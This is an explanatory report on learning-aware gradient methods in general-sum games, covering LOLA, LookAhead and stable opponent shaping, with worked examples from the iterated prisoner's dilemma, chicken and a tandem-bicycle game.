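# Learning-aware gradient methods in general-sum games, and whether they reach cooperative outcomes

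## Why do self-interested learners end in outcomes that are bad for all?

Multi-agent learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn while interacting with each other. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff, which depends partly on what the other agents do. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a fully cooperative game all players share one payoff. Researchers in this field mostly use "general-sum game" to mean a game between these two, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so the total payoff depends on what they do. Examples are drivers merging into one lane and a buyer and a seller haggling over a price.

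When agents in general-sum games pursue only their own payoff, they usually converge to outcomes that are poor for everyone, according to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Learning-aware methods try to avoid this by letting an agent take into account that the others are learning too.

### Gradient descent with more than one player

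The setting is a differentiable game, which *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) defines for any number of players n. Player i controls a list of real numbers θⁱ, its parameters, which might be the weights of a neural network or just a single probability. It tries to minimize its loss Lⁱ, a number that depends on every player's parameters. Each loss must be twice continuously differentiable.

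With one player this is ordinary minimisation. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, then reaches a local minimum under mild conditions. The obvious extension to several players is to let each of them run gradient descent on its own loss. Write ∇ᵢLⁱ for the gradient of player i's loss with respect to player i's own parameters, and stack these into one long vector, the simultaneous gradient ξ = (∇₁L¹, …, ∇ₙLⁿ). When all players step at once, the joint update is

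θ ← θ − αξ

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. (The players may have different learning rates; one shared α keeps the notation light.) An agent that learns in this way is a naive learner. It computes its gradient as though its opponents' parameters were fixed, "opponent" meaning any other agent in the game, whether or not its interests are opposed.

The assumption that the environment is fixed fails once the opponents also learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of two basic difficulties of general-sum games, since each agent's environment includes other learners and so keeps changing. Simple gradient descent can then fail even in a very small game. Let player 1 control x with loss xy, and player 2 control y with loss −xy. The origin is the only equilibrium. A naive step takes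 (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx), and the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1 + α². With α = 0.1 that is one per cent per step, and the players spiral outwards forever. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Letcher and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that ξ, the vector of each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters, is not the gradient of any single function.

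### Nash equilibria and stable fixed points

The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a differentiable game, the usual version is local, meaning that no player can lower its loss by making a small change to its own parameters while the other players' parameters stay fixed.

A Nash equilibrium can be a poor target for a learning algorithm, because all players may do better elsewhere. Letcher and colleagues give the example L¹ = L² = xy, where player 1 again controls x and player 2 controls y. The players have identical losses, so their interests don't conflict. At the origin, y = 0, so player 1's loss is zero whatever x it picks, and the same holds for player 2. Neither can gain by moving alone, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. But if they move together to x = 10 and y =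 −10, both losses fall to −100, and moving further in the same direction lowers them without limit.

Naive learners escape the origin, which is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the losses fall in some directions. Each step moves them from (x, y) to (x − αy, y − αx), which multiplies the sum x + y by 1 − α and the difference x − y by 1 + α. Unless x and y start out exactly equal, the difference comes to dominate and the losses fall.

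Letcher and colleagues exclude such points using the second derivatives of the game. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of ξ. It is the counterpart of the Hessian in ordinary minimisation, but it need not be symmetric, because its rows come from different players' losses. A stable fixed point is a point where ξ = 0 and H is positive semi-definite, meaning that uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u. If the players are displaced from the point by a small vector u, the naive step is roughly −αHu, and the condition ensures that this step does not point away from the fixed point. In the shared-loss game, H has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The negative eigenvalue violates the condition, so the origin is not a stable fixed point.

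A stable fixed point is the counterpart in games of a local minimum for a single loss, and most convergence results for learning-aware methods concern such points. The proofs of Letcher and colleagues also require H to be invertible. Naive learners do not necessarily end up at a stable fixed point. In the spiralling game above, uᵀHu is zero for every direction u, so the origin qualifies as one, but naive learners still move away from it because each step is at right angles to the direction of the origin. Letcher and colleagues made the definition wide enough to include this point because they thought a good algorithm should find it. Because the condition applies only at the point itself, a stable fixed point need not even be a Nash equilibrium. Neither concept ranks solutions, and a game can have many equilibria, some of them far worse for every player than others.

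### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case for that last problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. From here on, agents maximise payoffs rather than minimise losses. The table gives the payoffs used in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and in many later papers, with the row agent's payoff first.

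| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does (0 instead of −1 if the opponent cooperates, −2 instead of −3 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, though both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Some papers use other numbers with the same ordering, so raw scores from different papers are not always comparable. Lee and colleagues, for example, give 3 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperates.

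In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, or IPD, the same two agents play an endless series of rounds and can react to earlier ones. Foerster and colleagues let each agent remember one round, so five numbers describe its whole policy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They justify the short memory with a theorem by Press and Dyson, which implies that a player with a good strategy based on one round of memory can in effect limit the whole game to one round of memory. Payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.96 per round, so a payoff seventeen rounds away has about half the weight of one now. Multiplying the discounted total by 0.04 gives an average per round, on the same scale as the payoff table. With only five numbers per agent, a computer can calculate these scores and their gradients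 exactly, so failures in this game need not come from noisy estimates.

The two most important policies are always-defect, which sets all five probabilities to zero, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two agents playing tit-for-tat each earn −1 per round, while two playing always-defect each earn −2.

Mutual always-defect and mutual tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria. Against always-defect, cooperating earns −3 instead of −2 and does not change the opponent's later moves. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a discounted average of −1.92, while cooperating earns −1. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is also worse than cooperating throughout, because the agent gains one point in the first round but loses two in the next, when it cooperates while the opponent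 retaliates.

Fair cooperation and permanent defection are far from the only equilibria. Folk theorems show that, if players are patient enough, almost any payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of a repeated game, as long as the payoffs are feasible and each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the IPD, that minimum is −2. Suppose that agent 1 defects in every fourth round, agent 2 always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. (The agents need more than one round of memory to keep count.) Agent 1 averages about −0.75 and agent 2 about −1.5. This pattern is an equilibrium even though it favors agent 1. Agent 2 has no reason to deviate, because it would gain one point once and lose about half a point in every later round.

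A proof that a learning rule converges to an equilibrium does not show that the agents will do well. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves that when two players with two actions each follow their own payoff gradients, their average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies never settle. For agents without memory in the prisoner's dilemma, whose only choice is how often to cooperate, this means that each agent's average payoff converges to −2 per round.

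Memory makes better equilibria available, but learning does not by itself lead to them. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove something close to a folk theorem for learners. Suppose the players are patient and remember enough rounds. Then, for any payoffs the folk theorem allows, there is an equilibrium with nearly those payoffs to which independent gradient learners converge with high probability, provided they start close to it and take small steps. Where learners end up depends on where they start, so it matters how large each equilibrium's basin of attraction is, meaning the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave measuring these basins to later work.

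Some of that work now exists for learning rules other than plain gradient ascent. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied agents that learn the value of each action in a prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. For some parameters, always-defect is an equilibrium alongside a cooperative one in grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then stops. Making the agents revise their behaviour more gradually didn't change the set of equilibria, but it changed which starting points lead to each one, favouring cooperation under some conditions and defection under others. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, designed an exploration rule under which play settles, in the long run, near equilibria that make the worst-off player's payoff as high as possible. Which equilibrium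 the agents reach therefore depends partly on the learning rule.

### What makes an outcome prosocial

In this report, an outcome is "prosocial" if it has a high total payoff and leaves no player exploited. Examples are mutual cooperation in the IPD and a fair split in a bargaining game. The word comes from the literature, where *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) applies it to solutions and equilibria.

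Both halves of the definition are necessary. Mutual defection fails the requirement on total payoff and is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. But requiring only that an outcome not be Pareto-dominated would be too weak. If one agent always cooperates and the other always defects, the payoffs are −3 and 0, and no change can help the first without hurting the second. This outcome is therefore not Pareto-dominated, even though the first agent does worse than under mutual defection.

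"Prosocial" describes an outcome, whatever the agents' motives. Every agent in this report maximises only its own payoff, so when agents cooperate, they do so "out of self-interest", as Foerster and colleagues put it. The term also covers only the effects on the players. Wang and Wu apply their rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and show that under suitable conditions even the least profitable firm ends up earning more than it would in a competitive equilibrium. The firms have cooperated successfully, though their customers would regard the result as a cartel.

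### Why naive learners defect

Naive learners, which climb the gradient of their own payoff, mostly fail to find tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), even though it is an equilibrium and halves the loss from defection. Foerster and colleagues report that randomly initialised naive learners learn to defect with high probability, even with exact gradients, and that their scores end close to −2.

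Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain this with a formula. They describe the prisoner's dilemma as an exchange of gifts in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other agent receives b, with b greater than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, a lone cooperator gets −1, a lone defector gets 2, and mutual defection gives each agent 0. Subtracting 2 from each payoff gives the values in the table, −1, −3, 0 and −2, and this constant shift doesn't change any gradient.

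Wolfe and Plotkin also simplify the strategies to reactive ones, which have two parameters: p, the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the opponent defected. The agent's own last move has no effect. The difference r = p − q is the agent's reciprocity, or how much its behaviour depends on the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat has r = 1. Always-defect and always-cooperate both have r = 0, since each does the same thing whatever the opponent did. They keep p and q slightly away from 0 and 1, so that the first round has no lasting influence, and use long-run average payoffs without discounting.

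Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run rates at which agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 1 receives b whenever agent 2 cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself, so its payoff is bx₂ − cx₁. Agent 2 cooperates at the base rate q₂, plus an extra r₂ in response to each cooperation by agent 1, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Putting the second equation into the first gives

payoff of agent 1 = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

For agent 1 the opponent's strategy is a given, and everything turns on the sign of br₂ − c. One more unit of cooperation costs c and brings back br₂. It pays only if the opponent's reciprocity r₂ exceeds c/b, which for the standard payoffs is 1/2. The full gradient has the same factor in both components:

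∂/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c)(q₁r₂ + q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

∂/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − q₂ − p₁r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

The remaining factors are always positive, so a naive learner raises both of its cooperation probabilities when r₂ is above 1/2 and lowers both when r₂ is below 1/2. When r₂ is exactly 1/2, the gradient is zero and agent 1's choices don't affect its payoff.

Suppose agent 1 has p₁ = q₁ = 0.5, so it cooperates half the time regardless. Its first opponent, agent 2, has p₂ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, so r₂ = 0.2. Agent 2 also cooperates half the time, and agent 1 earns −1.5 on the scale of the table. If agent 1 raised its cooperation rate from 0.5 to 0.6, agent 2's would rise only to 0.52, and agent 1's payoff would drop to −1.56. Both components of the gradient are −0.3, so the naive learner moves towards defection.

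If agent 2 instead has p₂ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1, then r₂ = 0.8. It still cooperates half the time, and agent 1 still earns −1.5. But if agent 1 raised its cooperation rate to 0.6, agent 2's rate would now rise to 0.58 and agent 1's payoff to −1.44. Both components of agent 1's gradient are +0.3. The two opponents cooperate equally often, but agent 1 learns to defect more against the first and cooperate more with the second, because only the second cooperates more when agent 1 does.

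Most opponents are like the first. If p₂ and q₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that r₂ exceeds 1/2 is one in eight, and the chance that both agents in a pair clear the threshold is one in sixty-four. What happens next can be followed for two naive learners that both start at p = q = 0.5. Neither reciprocates at all, so both begin to cooperate less. As defection spreads, each agent finds itself more and more often replying to a defection, and q comes to matter more than p and falls faster. That difference in speed does build up some reciprocity by accident. It does not build up enough: with small steps, q reaches the bottom when p is still about 0.3, which leaves r at about 0.3, short of 1/2. From there p declines too, slowly, because an agent whose opponent hardly ever cooperates seldom has occasion to use it. The pair ends at always-defect. Had p still been above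 1/2 when q ran out, the sign would have flipped and both agents would have started to climb towards tit-for-tat. Starting points that allow this exist, but they are the minority. (In a large population whose members learn at different speeds, Wolfe and Plotkin found, enough reciprocity can survive to turn the slide around.)

The formula is exact only for reactive strategies and undiscounted payoffs, whereas the agents of Foerster and colleagues have five parameters and a discount factor of 0.96. Discounting only moves the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.52, because the opponent's reply arrives one round late and so carries a weight of 0.96. The extra parameters matter more, since a single number r cannot describe an agent that also reacts to its own last move. The reason for the slide still applies, because cooperating raises an agent's payoff only if the opponent responds to it strongly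 enough, and agents that start at random mostly do not.

The formula also shows that the naive gradient leaves out each agent's effect on the other's learning. Agent 1's gradient depends on r₂, and agent 2's depends on r₁, so an agent can turn its opponent's learning towards cooperation by keeping its own reciprocity above the threshold. Suppose agent 1 stays at p₁ = 0.95 and q₁ = 0.05 while a naive opponent starts from p₂ = q₂ = 0.5. At first agent 1 earns −1.5. But the opponent now faces a reciprocity of 0.9, so both of its parameters rise until it cooperates almost always, and agent 1's payoff climbs to about −0.95. If agent 1 is also a naive learner, it never reaches that payoff, because its gradient is computed with the opponent's reciprocity fixed at zero, and it lowers both p₁ and q₁ from the first step.

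## How does an agent take account of another agent's learning?

A naive learner responds to its opponent's current parameters, but by the time the response takes effect, those parameters have changed, partly in reaction to the learner. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), includes a prediction of the opponent's next learning step in the agent's own gradient. The derivation below uses losses, which agents minimise, while the two named games, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, use payoffs, which agents maximise.

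### Three terms

Take two players with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ (with subscripts here, to keep the labels apart from powers). A naive learner computes how its loss L¹(θ₁, θ₂) changes with θ₁. A LOLA agent works instead with the loss it will have after the opponent's next step,

L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

and predicts that step by treating the opponent as a naive learner:

Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L²(θ₁, θ₂)

Here α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that the agent assumes its opponent uses. In this derivation, α is also the agent's own learning rate. Because the opponent's loss L² depends on θ₁, the agent can change the opponent's predicted step by changing θ₁.

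If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent line, gives

L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ L¹ + (∇₂L¹)ᵀΔθ₂

The added product measures how much agent 1 gains or loses from the opponent's step. Both of its factors depend on θ₁. The product rule therefore turns it into two terms, and the gradient with respect to θ₁ has three:

∇₁L¹ + (∇₁₂L¹)Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L¹

The first term is agent 1's own gradient, which a naive learner follows. The second, the anticipation term, corrects that gradient for the opponent's expected step, Δθ₂. It multiplies Δθ₂ by ∇₁₂L¹, the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which describes how agent 1's gradient changes as θ₂ changes. The third, the shaping term, multiplies the effect of θ₁ on the opponent's step by the effect of that step on agent 1's loss. This pushes θ₁ towards values that make the opponent learn in ways that lower agent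 1's loss.

The spiralling game from the previous section, with losses L¹ = xy and L² = −xy, shows all three terms. Player 1 predicts that y will change by αx. Its own gradient is y, and the anticipation and shaping terms are each αx, for a total of y + 2αx. With α = 0.1, the squared distance from the origin grows by one per cent per step when both players are naive learners. It shrinks by about one per cent per step if both add the anticipation term, and by about three per cent if they also add the shaping term.

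The two added terms are equal in this game because L² = −L¹. They would also be equal if the players had the same loss (L² = L¹). The terms for anticipating the opponent and shaping it can point in different directions only in other games, such as those where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term by holding ∇₂L¹ constant when differentiating, because they were interested in steering the opponent's learning. They left the effect of the missing term to later work. Their rule therefore consists of the agent's own gradient and the shaping term, with separate step sizes for the agent and its model of the opponent. Letcher and colleagues restored the anticipation term, and their convergence proofs depend on it. In later papers, "LOLA" usually means the rule with all three terms.

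### Exact LOLA and Taylor LOLA

LOLA can also be computed without the tangent-line approximation. Willi and colleagues call the rule just derived Taylor LOLA and distinguish it from exact LOLA, which differentiates L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. Exact LOLA evaluates its gradients at the opponent's predicted parameters, while Taylor LOLA extrapolates from the current ones. The two rules are identical when L¹ is linear in θ₂, as in the spiralling game, and nearly identical when the predicted step is small.

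Among the games that Willi and colleagues tried, the choice between Taylor LOLA and exact LOLA changed the learned behaviour only in chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. At high look-ahead rates, Taylor LOLA agents crashed, while exact LOLA agents swerved.

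A small calculation shows how the approximation can cause a crash. Give each driver one parameter, the log-odds of swerving, and start both at zero, which is a probability of one half. Set the learning rate and the look-ahead rate to 1. Each driver then predicts that the other's log-odds will jump to 12.25, which makes swerving almost certain. But the tangent line keeps the slope from one half, so at 12.25 it gives a "probability" of swerving of about 3.6. Going straight appears highly rewarding against such an opponent, and the shaping term likewise exaggerates the reward for scaring the opponent into swerving. A Taylor LOLA driver moves its log-odds by 144 towards going straight, compared with 0.25 for an exact LOLA driver. After one Taylor step both drivers go straight practically every time, and their gradients at such extreme log-odds are so close to zero that they never recover.

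### LookAhead

The anticipation term is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser used it in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010), where each agent forecasts its opponent's next strategy and follows its own gradient against that forecast. The agent treats the forecast as fixed when it differentiates, so its update has no shaping term. Letcher and colleagues named this rule LookAhead.

Zhang and Lesser proved that in games with two players and two actions each, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if at least one player forecasts the other's learning, even if the other learns naively. Plain gradient ascent guarantees only that average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. The forecast must not reach too far ahead, because an agent that overestimates how far its opponent will move can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that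 players will cooperate, since the only equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

Letcher and colleagues write both rules for any number of players in one line each. Recall that ξ stacks the players' own gradients and that H is the matrix of derivatives of ξ. Let H_o be H with its diagonal blocks set to zero, so that it keeps only the effect of each player's parameters on the other players' gradients, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

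LookAhead: (I − αH_o)ξ

LOLA: (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ

and the players subtract α times this vector from their parameters. The vector χ collects the shaping terms. With two players, its entry for player 1 is (∇₂₁L²)ᵀ∇₂L¹, and with more players each entry is a sum over the opponents.

Letcher and colleagues also question whether differentiating through the opponent's step is legitimate. When both agents update simultaneously, the opponent computes its step from agent 1's old parameters, so agent 1's choice of new θ₁ has no effect on the step that LOLA differentiates. Their objection is correct, but the new θ₁ does affect the opponent's following step, so LOLA counts a real influence one step early.

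The separation between responding and shaping also applies to opponents that aren't gradient learners. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, consider any opponent with an internal state that changes smoothly in response to the agent's parameters. The agent's gradient then has a direct term, which holds the opponent's state fixed, and a shaping term, which runs through the change in that state. LOLA is the case in which the state is the opponent's parameters and the change is a gradient step. Its direct term is evaluated at the predicted parameters, so it contains both the agent's own gradient and the anticipation. In Sane and colleagues' method, the state is the opponent's belief about the agent's hidden role in games such as Avalon. A belief over a few roles takes far fewer numbers to represent than the weights of a neural network, and Bayes'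 rule can be used to compute how it changes.

### What the shaping term does in the prisoner's dilemma

A reactive agent cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and q after its opponent defects. A naive opponent learns to cooperate more only if the agent's reciprocity, p − q, exceeds 1/2. This threshold, from Wolfe and Plotkin, makes the shaping term easy to calculate.

Suppose agent 1 is at the threshold, with p₁ = 0.75 and q₁ = 0.25, and the opponent cooperates half the time whatever happens (p₂ = q₂ = 0.5). The opponent's gradient is zero, so agent 1 has no movement to anticipate, but it can create some by changing its own policy. If agent 1 raises p₁ by 0.1, its reciprocity (p₁ − q₁) becomes 0.6, and the opponent's gradient becomes 0.11 for p₂ and 0.09 for q₂, both towards cooperation. If agent 1 lowers q₁ by 0.1 instead, the gradient becomes 0.09 for p₂ and 0.11 for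 q₂. Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection both move the opponent's learning towards cooperation because both increase agent 1's reciprocity.

Agent 1 must weigh this against the immediate effect on its payoff. Since the opponent doesn't yet reciprocate, raising p₁ by 0.1 lowers agent 1's payoff by about 0.05 per round. With a look-ahead rate of 0.5, the opponent's extra cooperation after its next step adds about 0.075 per round, so the change is a net gain. Lowering q₁ by 0.1 raises agent 1's payoff by about 0.05 per round immediately and by about another 0.075 after the opponent's step.

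The table gives the three terms at this point and at p = q = 0.5 for both agents, the starting point from which naive learners moved toward defection in the previous section. A positive value means that the term increases a probability. The look-ahead rate is 0.5 throughout.

| | From p₁ = q₁ = 0.5: p₁ | q₁ | From p₁ = 0.75, q₁ = 0.25: p₁ | q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
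| Anticipation | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping | +1 | −1 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Sum | +0.75 | −1.75 | +0.25 | −1.25 |

At both points a LOLA agent raises p₁ and lowers q₁, which moves it towards tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0). In self-play with all five parameters, the LOLA agents of Foerster and colleagues also mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. The agent becomes reciprocal without any built-in preference for reciprocity, because reciprocating teaches a naive opponent to cooperate, and that raises the agent's own payoff.

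The result depends on the look-ahead rate, because the anticipation and shaping terms grow in proportion to it while the agent's own gradient stays the same. From p₁ = q₁ = 0.5, the agent raises p₁ only if the rate is above 0.2, and from the threshold only if it is above 1/3. Below those values p₁ falls, but more slowly than q₁, so some reciprocity builds up. That alone doesn't guarantee that reciprocity passes 1/2 before both probabilities reach zero.

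The LookAhead agent in the first two columns uses only its own gradient and the anticipation term, which sum to −0.25 for p₁ and −0.75 for q₁, so it lowers both. A higher look-ahead rate wouldn't make it cooperate, because the value it computes for cooperating depends on the opponent's predicted reciprocity, and an opponent that lowers p₂ and q₂ equally still has none. This is consistent with the experiments of Letcher and colleagues, in which LookAhead agents mostly defected in the iterated game.

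### Estimating the terms from play

The iterated prisoner's dilemma has a usable formula for the expected payoff. When a neural network chooses the actions in a game with many states, there is no such formula, so the agent has to estimate the derivatives from sampled episodes.

For its own gradient it can use the standard policy gradient. Let τ be an episode, R¹(τ) agent 1's discounted total payoff in it, and π¹(τ) the probability that agent 1's policy assigns to the actions it took. If V¹ is the expected value of R¹, then

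∇₁V¹ = E[R¹(τ) ∇₁log π¹(τ)]

In words, the agent makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to how well the episode went. The shaping term also needs the mixed second derivative of the opponent's expected payoff V². Foerster and colleagues show that

∇₁∇₂V² = E[R²(τ) ∇₁log π¹(τ) (∇₂log π²(τ))ᵀ]

The two agents choose their actions independently, so the probability of an episode contains π¹(τ) and π²(τ) as separate factors. Differentiating with respect to one agent's parameters leaves the other agent's factor unchanged. The agent can therefore compute the second derivative of the payoff with respect to both agents' parameters from first derivatives of the two policies.

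The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it multiplies a payoff by two sums that each run over many actions. Foerster and colleagues reduced the noise by crediting each payoff only to actions taken before it or at the same time. They still used batches of 4,000 episodes, and both policies stayed fixed while the agents collected them.

Deriving such formulas by hand is laborious, and using software to differentiate the usual estimator a second time gives wrong answers. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) illustrate the error in *DiCE* with a coin that lands heads with probability θ and gives a loss of 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The expected loss is 1 + θ − 2θ², whose second derivative is −4. The usual estimator gives −2 because it treats part of the sampled loss as a constant.

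Their remedy, the DiCE estimator, multiplies each payoff by

exp(s − ⊥(s))

where s is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions that could have influenced the payoff, and ⊥ is an instruction to treat its argument as a constant when differentiating. As a number the factor is always exp(0) = 1, so it doesn't alter the payoff. But its derivative is the factor itself times the derivative of s, which is what the policy gradient requires, and since the factor survives each differentiation, the software can differentiate as often as it likes.

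In LOLA-DiCE, the agent copies the opponent's parameters, samples episodes against the copy, and updates the copy as a naive learner would, while the software records how that update depends on θ₁. It can repeat this for several steps. Then it samples episodes against the updated copy and differentiates its own payoff through the whole record. This is the sampled counterpart of exact LOLA. It needs no Taylor expansion, includes the anticipation term automatically, and can account for more than one of the opponent's learning steps, but each step requires extra simulated play.

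In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with batches of 64 episodes and five runs per method, agents trained with the original LOLA estimator did not learn stably, while LOLA-DiCE agents reached high joint payoffs. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes LOLA-DiCE as a more direct and stable way to reproduce the original results, but notes that the supporting experiments used tabular policies, which store one number for each situation, in the game with one round of memory.

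### Fitting the opponent's parameters

All these versions use the opponent's parameters θ₂, which a real opponent may not reveal. Foerster and colleagues replace them with an estimate fitted to the opponent's observed actions by maximum likelihood. The agent looks for the parameters under which those actions would have been most probable:

θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π_θ₂(u²ₜ | sₜ)

Here u²ₜ is the opponent's action at time t, and sₜ is the situation in which it acted. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the agent makes this estimate by counting. If the opponent cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the estimated probability that it cooperates in that situation is 0.75. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent keeps refitting the estimate to the most recent data.

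With neural networks, the agent can't recover the opponent's true weights, since many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. At best it can find a network that acts like the opponent, and a gradient step may not change the behaviour of both networks in the same way. Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA agents with and without access to each other's parameters in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the other's colour hurts the other agent. Agents with access picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and agents that fitted models of each other did so about 60 per cent of the time. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

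### What a LOLA agent has to know

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, criticise LOLA for its noisy higher derivatives, its reliance on knowing the opponent's learning rule, and its restriction to immediate effects on the opponent's learning. They add that the refinements by Letcher and colleagues and by Willi and colleagues have the same core limitations. A year earlier, Meulemans and colleagues had derived a policy gradient that needs neither higher derivatives nor access to the opponents' policies and learning rules. A LOLA agent, by contrast, depends on the following:

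- It knows the opponent's payoffs, since the predicted step is a gradient of L². In the prisoner's dilemma the rules of the game supply them. A buyer haggling with a seller usually doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, and a model fitted to the seller's actions gives only a policy, not the payoffs behind it.
- It knows the opponent's parameters, or has a good enough fit.
- It knows how the opponent learns, including the learning rate and the way the opponent encodes its policy. An opponent that stores log-odds instead of probabilities moves differently under the same rule. At a probability of one half, a small gradient step on the log-odds changes the probability by only a sixteenth as much as a step with the same learning rate on the probability itself, and near 0 or 1 by far less. In the table above, a look-ahead rate of 0.5 on probabilities would correspond to a rate of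 8 on log-odds.
- One step of foresight is enough. The agent gives no weight to a change that would pay only after the opponent had made many updates. LOLA-DiCE can simulate several updates, but it holds the agent's own parameters fixed while it does so.
- The opponent is a naive learner. When two LOLA agents learn together, both make this assumption and both are wrong, because each agent's real step contains a shaping term that the other agent's prediction omits.

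## Can awareness leave every agent worse off?

Two LOLA agents can both end up worse off than two naive learners that start from the same point. Letcher and colleagues showed this with a small game about a tandem bicycle, and designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) to prevent it. Throughout this section, agents minimise losses, and α is both their learning rate and their look-ahead rate.

### The tandem game

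Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their losses are

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x

L² = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term is the cost of working against each other. It is zero when y = −x, which means one rider pedals forwards, the other pedals backwards, and the bicycle moves. The terms −2x and −2y reflect that each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards.

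In terms of the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, the losses are s² − s − d for rider 1 and s² − s + d for rider 2. When both riders use the same learning rule, each of the rules discussed here changes x and y by equal amounts, so d keeps its starting value. Learning therefore changes only the part of the loss that the riders share, s² − s.

Each rider's own gradient is 2(s − 1), where s = x + y, so naive learners with a small learning rate settle on the line x + y = 1. Every point on that line is a stable fixed point where the two losses sum to zero.

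A rider that uses Taylor LOLA adds the anticipation term, −4α(s − 1), and the shaping term, −4αs. The total is zero when

s = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

This is greater than 1 whenever α is below 1/4, the same range in which LOLA riders converge. With α = 0.1, they stop at s = 4/3, where the shared part of the loss is 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9, so each rider's loss is 4/9 higher than if both had learned naively. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times at this learning rate from random starting points near the origin, and the LOLA riders' average loss was 4/9. A smaller α reduces this extra loss, to about 0.02 at α = 0.01, but slows learning.

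The shared part of the loss is lowest at s = 1/2, where each rider would be better off by 1/4 than at s = 1. But at s = 1/2 each rider can lower its own loss by pedalling harder, much as each player in the prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting. Naive learners therefore continue to s = 1, and LOLA riders go further still.

### Why each rider pushes too hard

Suppose the riders are at s = 1 and rider 1 considers raising x by a small amount δ. It assumes that rider 2 is a naive learner and will respond by lowering y by 2αδ. At s = 1, L¹ falls by 2 for each unit that y falls, so rider 1 expects to gain 4αδ. Rider 2 makes the same calculation, so both pedal harder and neither gives way. They stop at s = 4/3, where the direct increase in each rider's loss from pedalling harder cancels the gain it still expects from the other's retreat. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

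The same expectation is correct when the opponent is naive. With α = 0.1, a LOLA rider and a naive rider soon reach s = 1.125. From then on, the LOLA rider raises x by 0.025 at every step and the naive rider lowers y by the same amount. The LOLA rider's loss therefore falls by 0.05 per step, without limit, and the naive rider's rises at the same rate. LOLA thus exploits a naive learner in this game, but both riders end up worse off when both use it.

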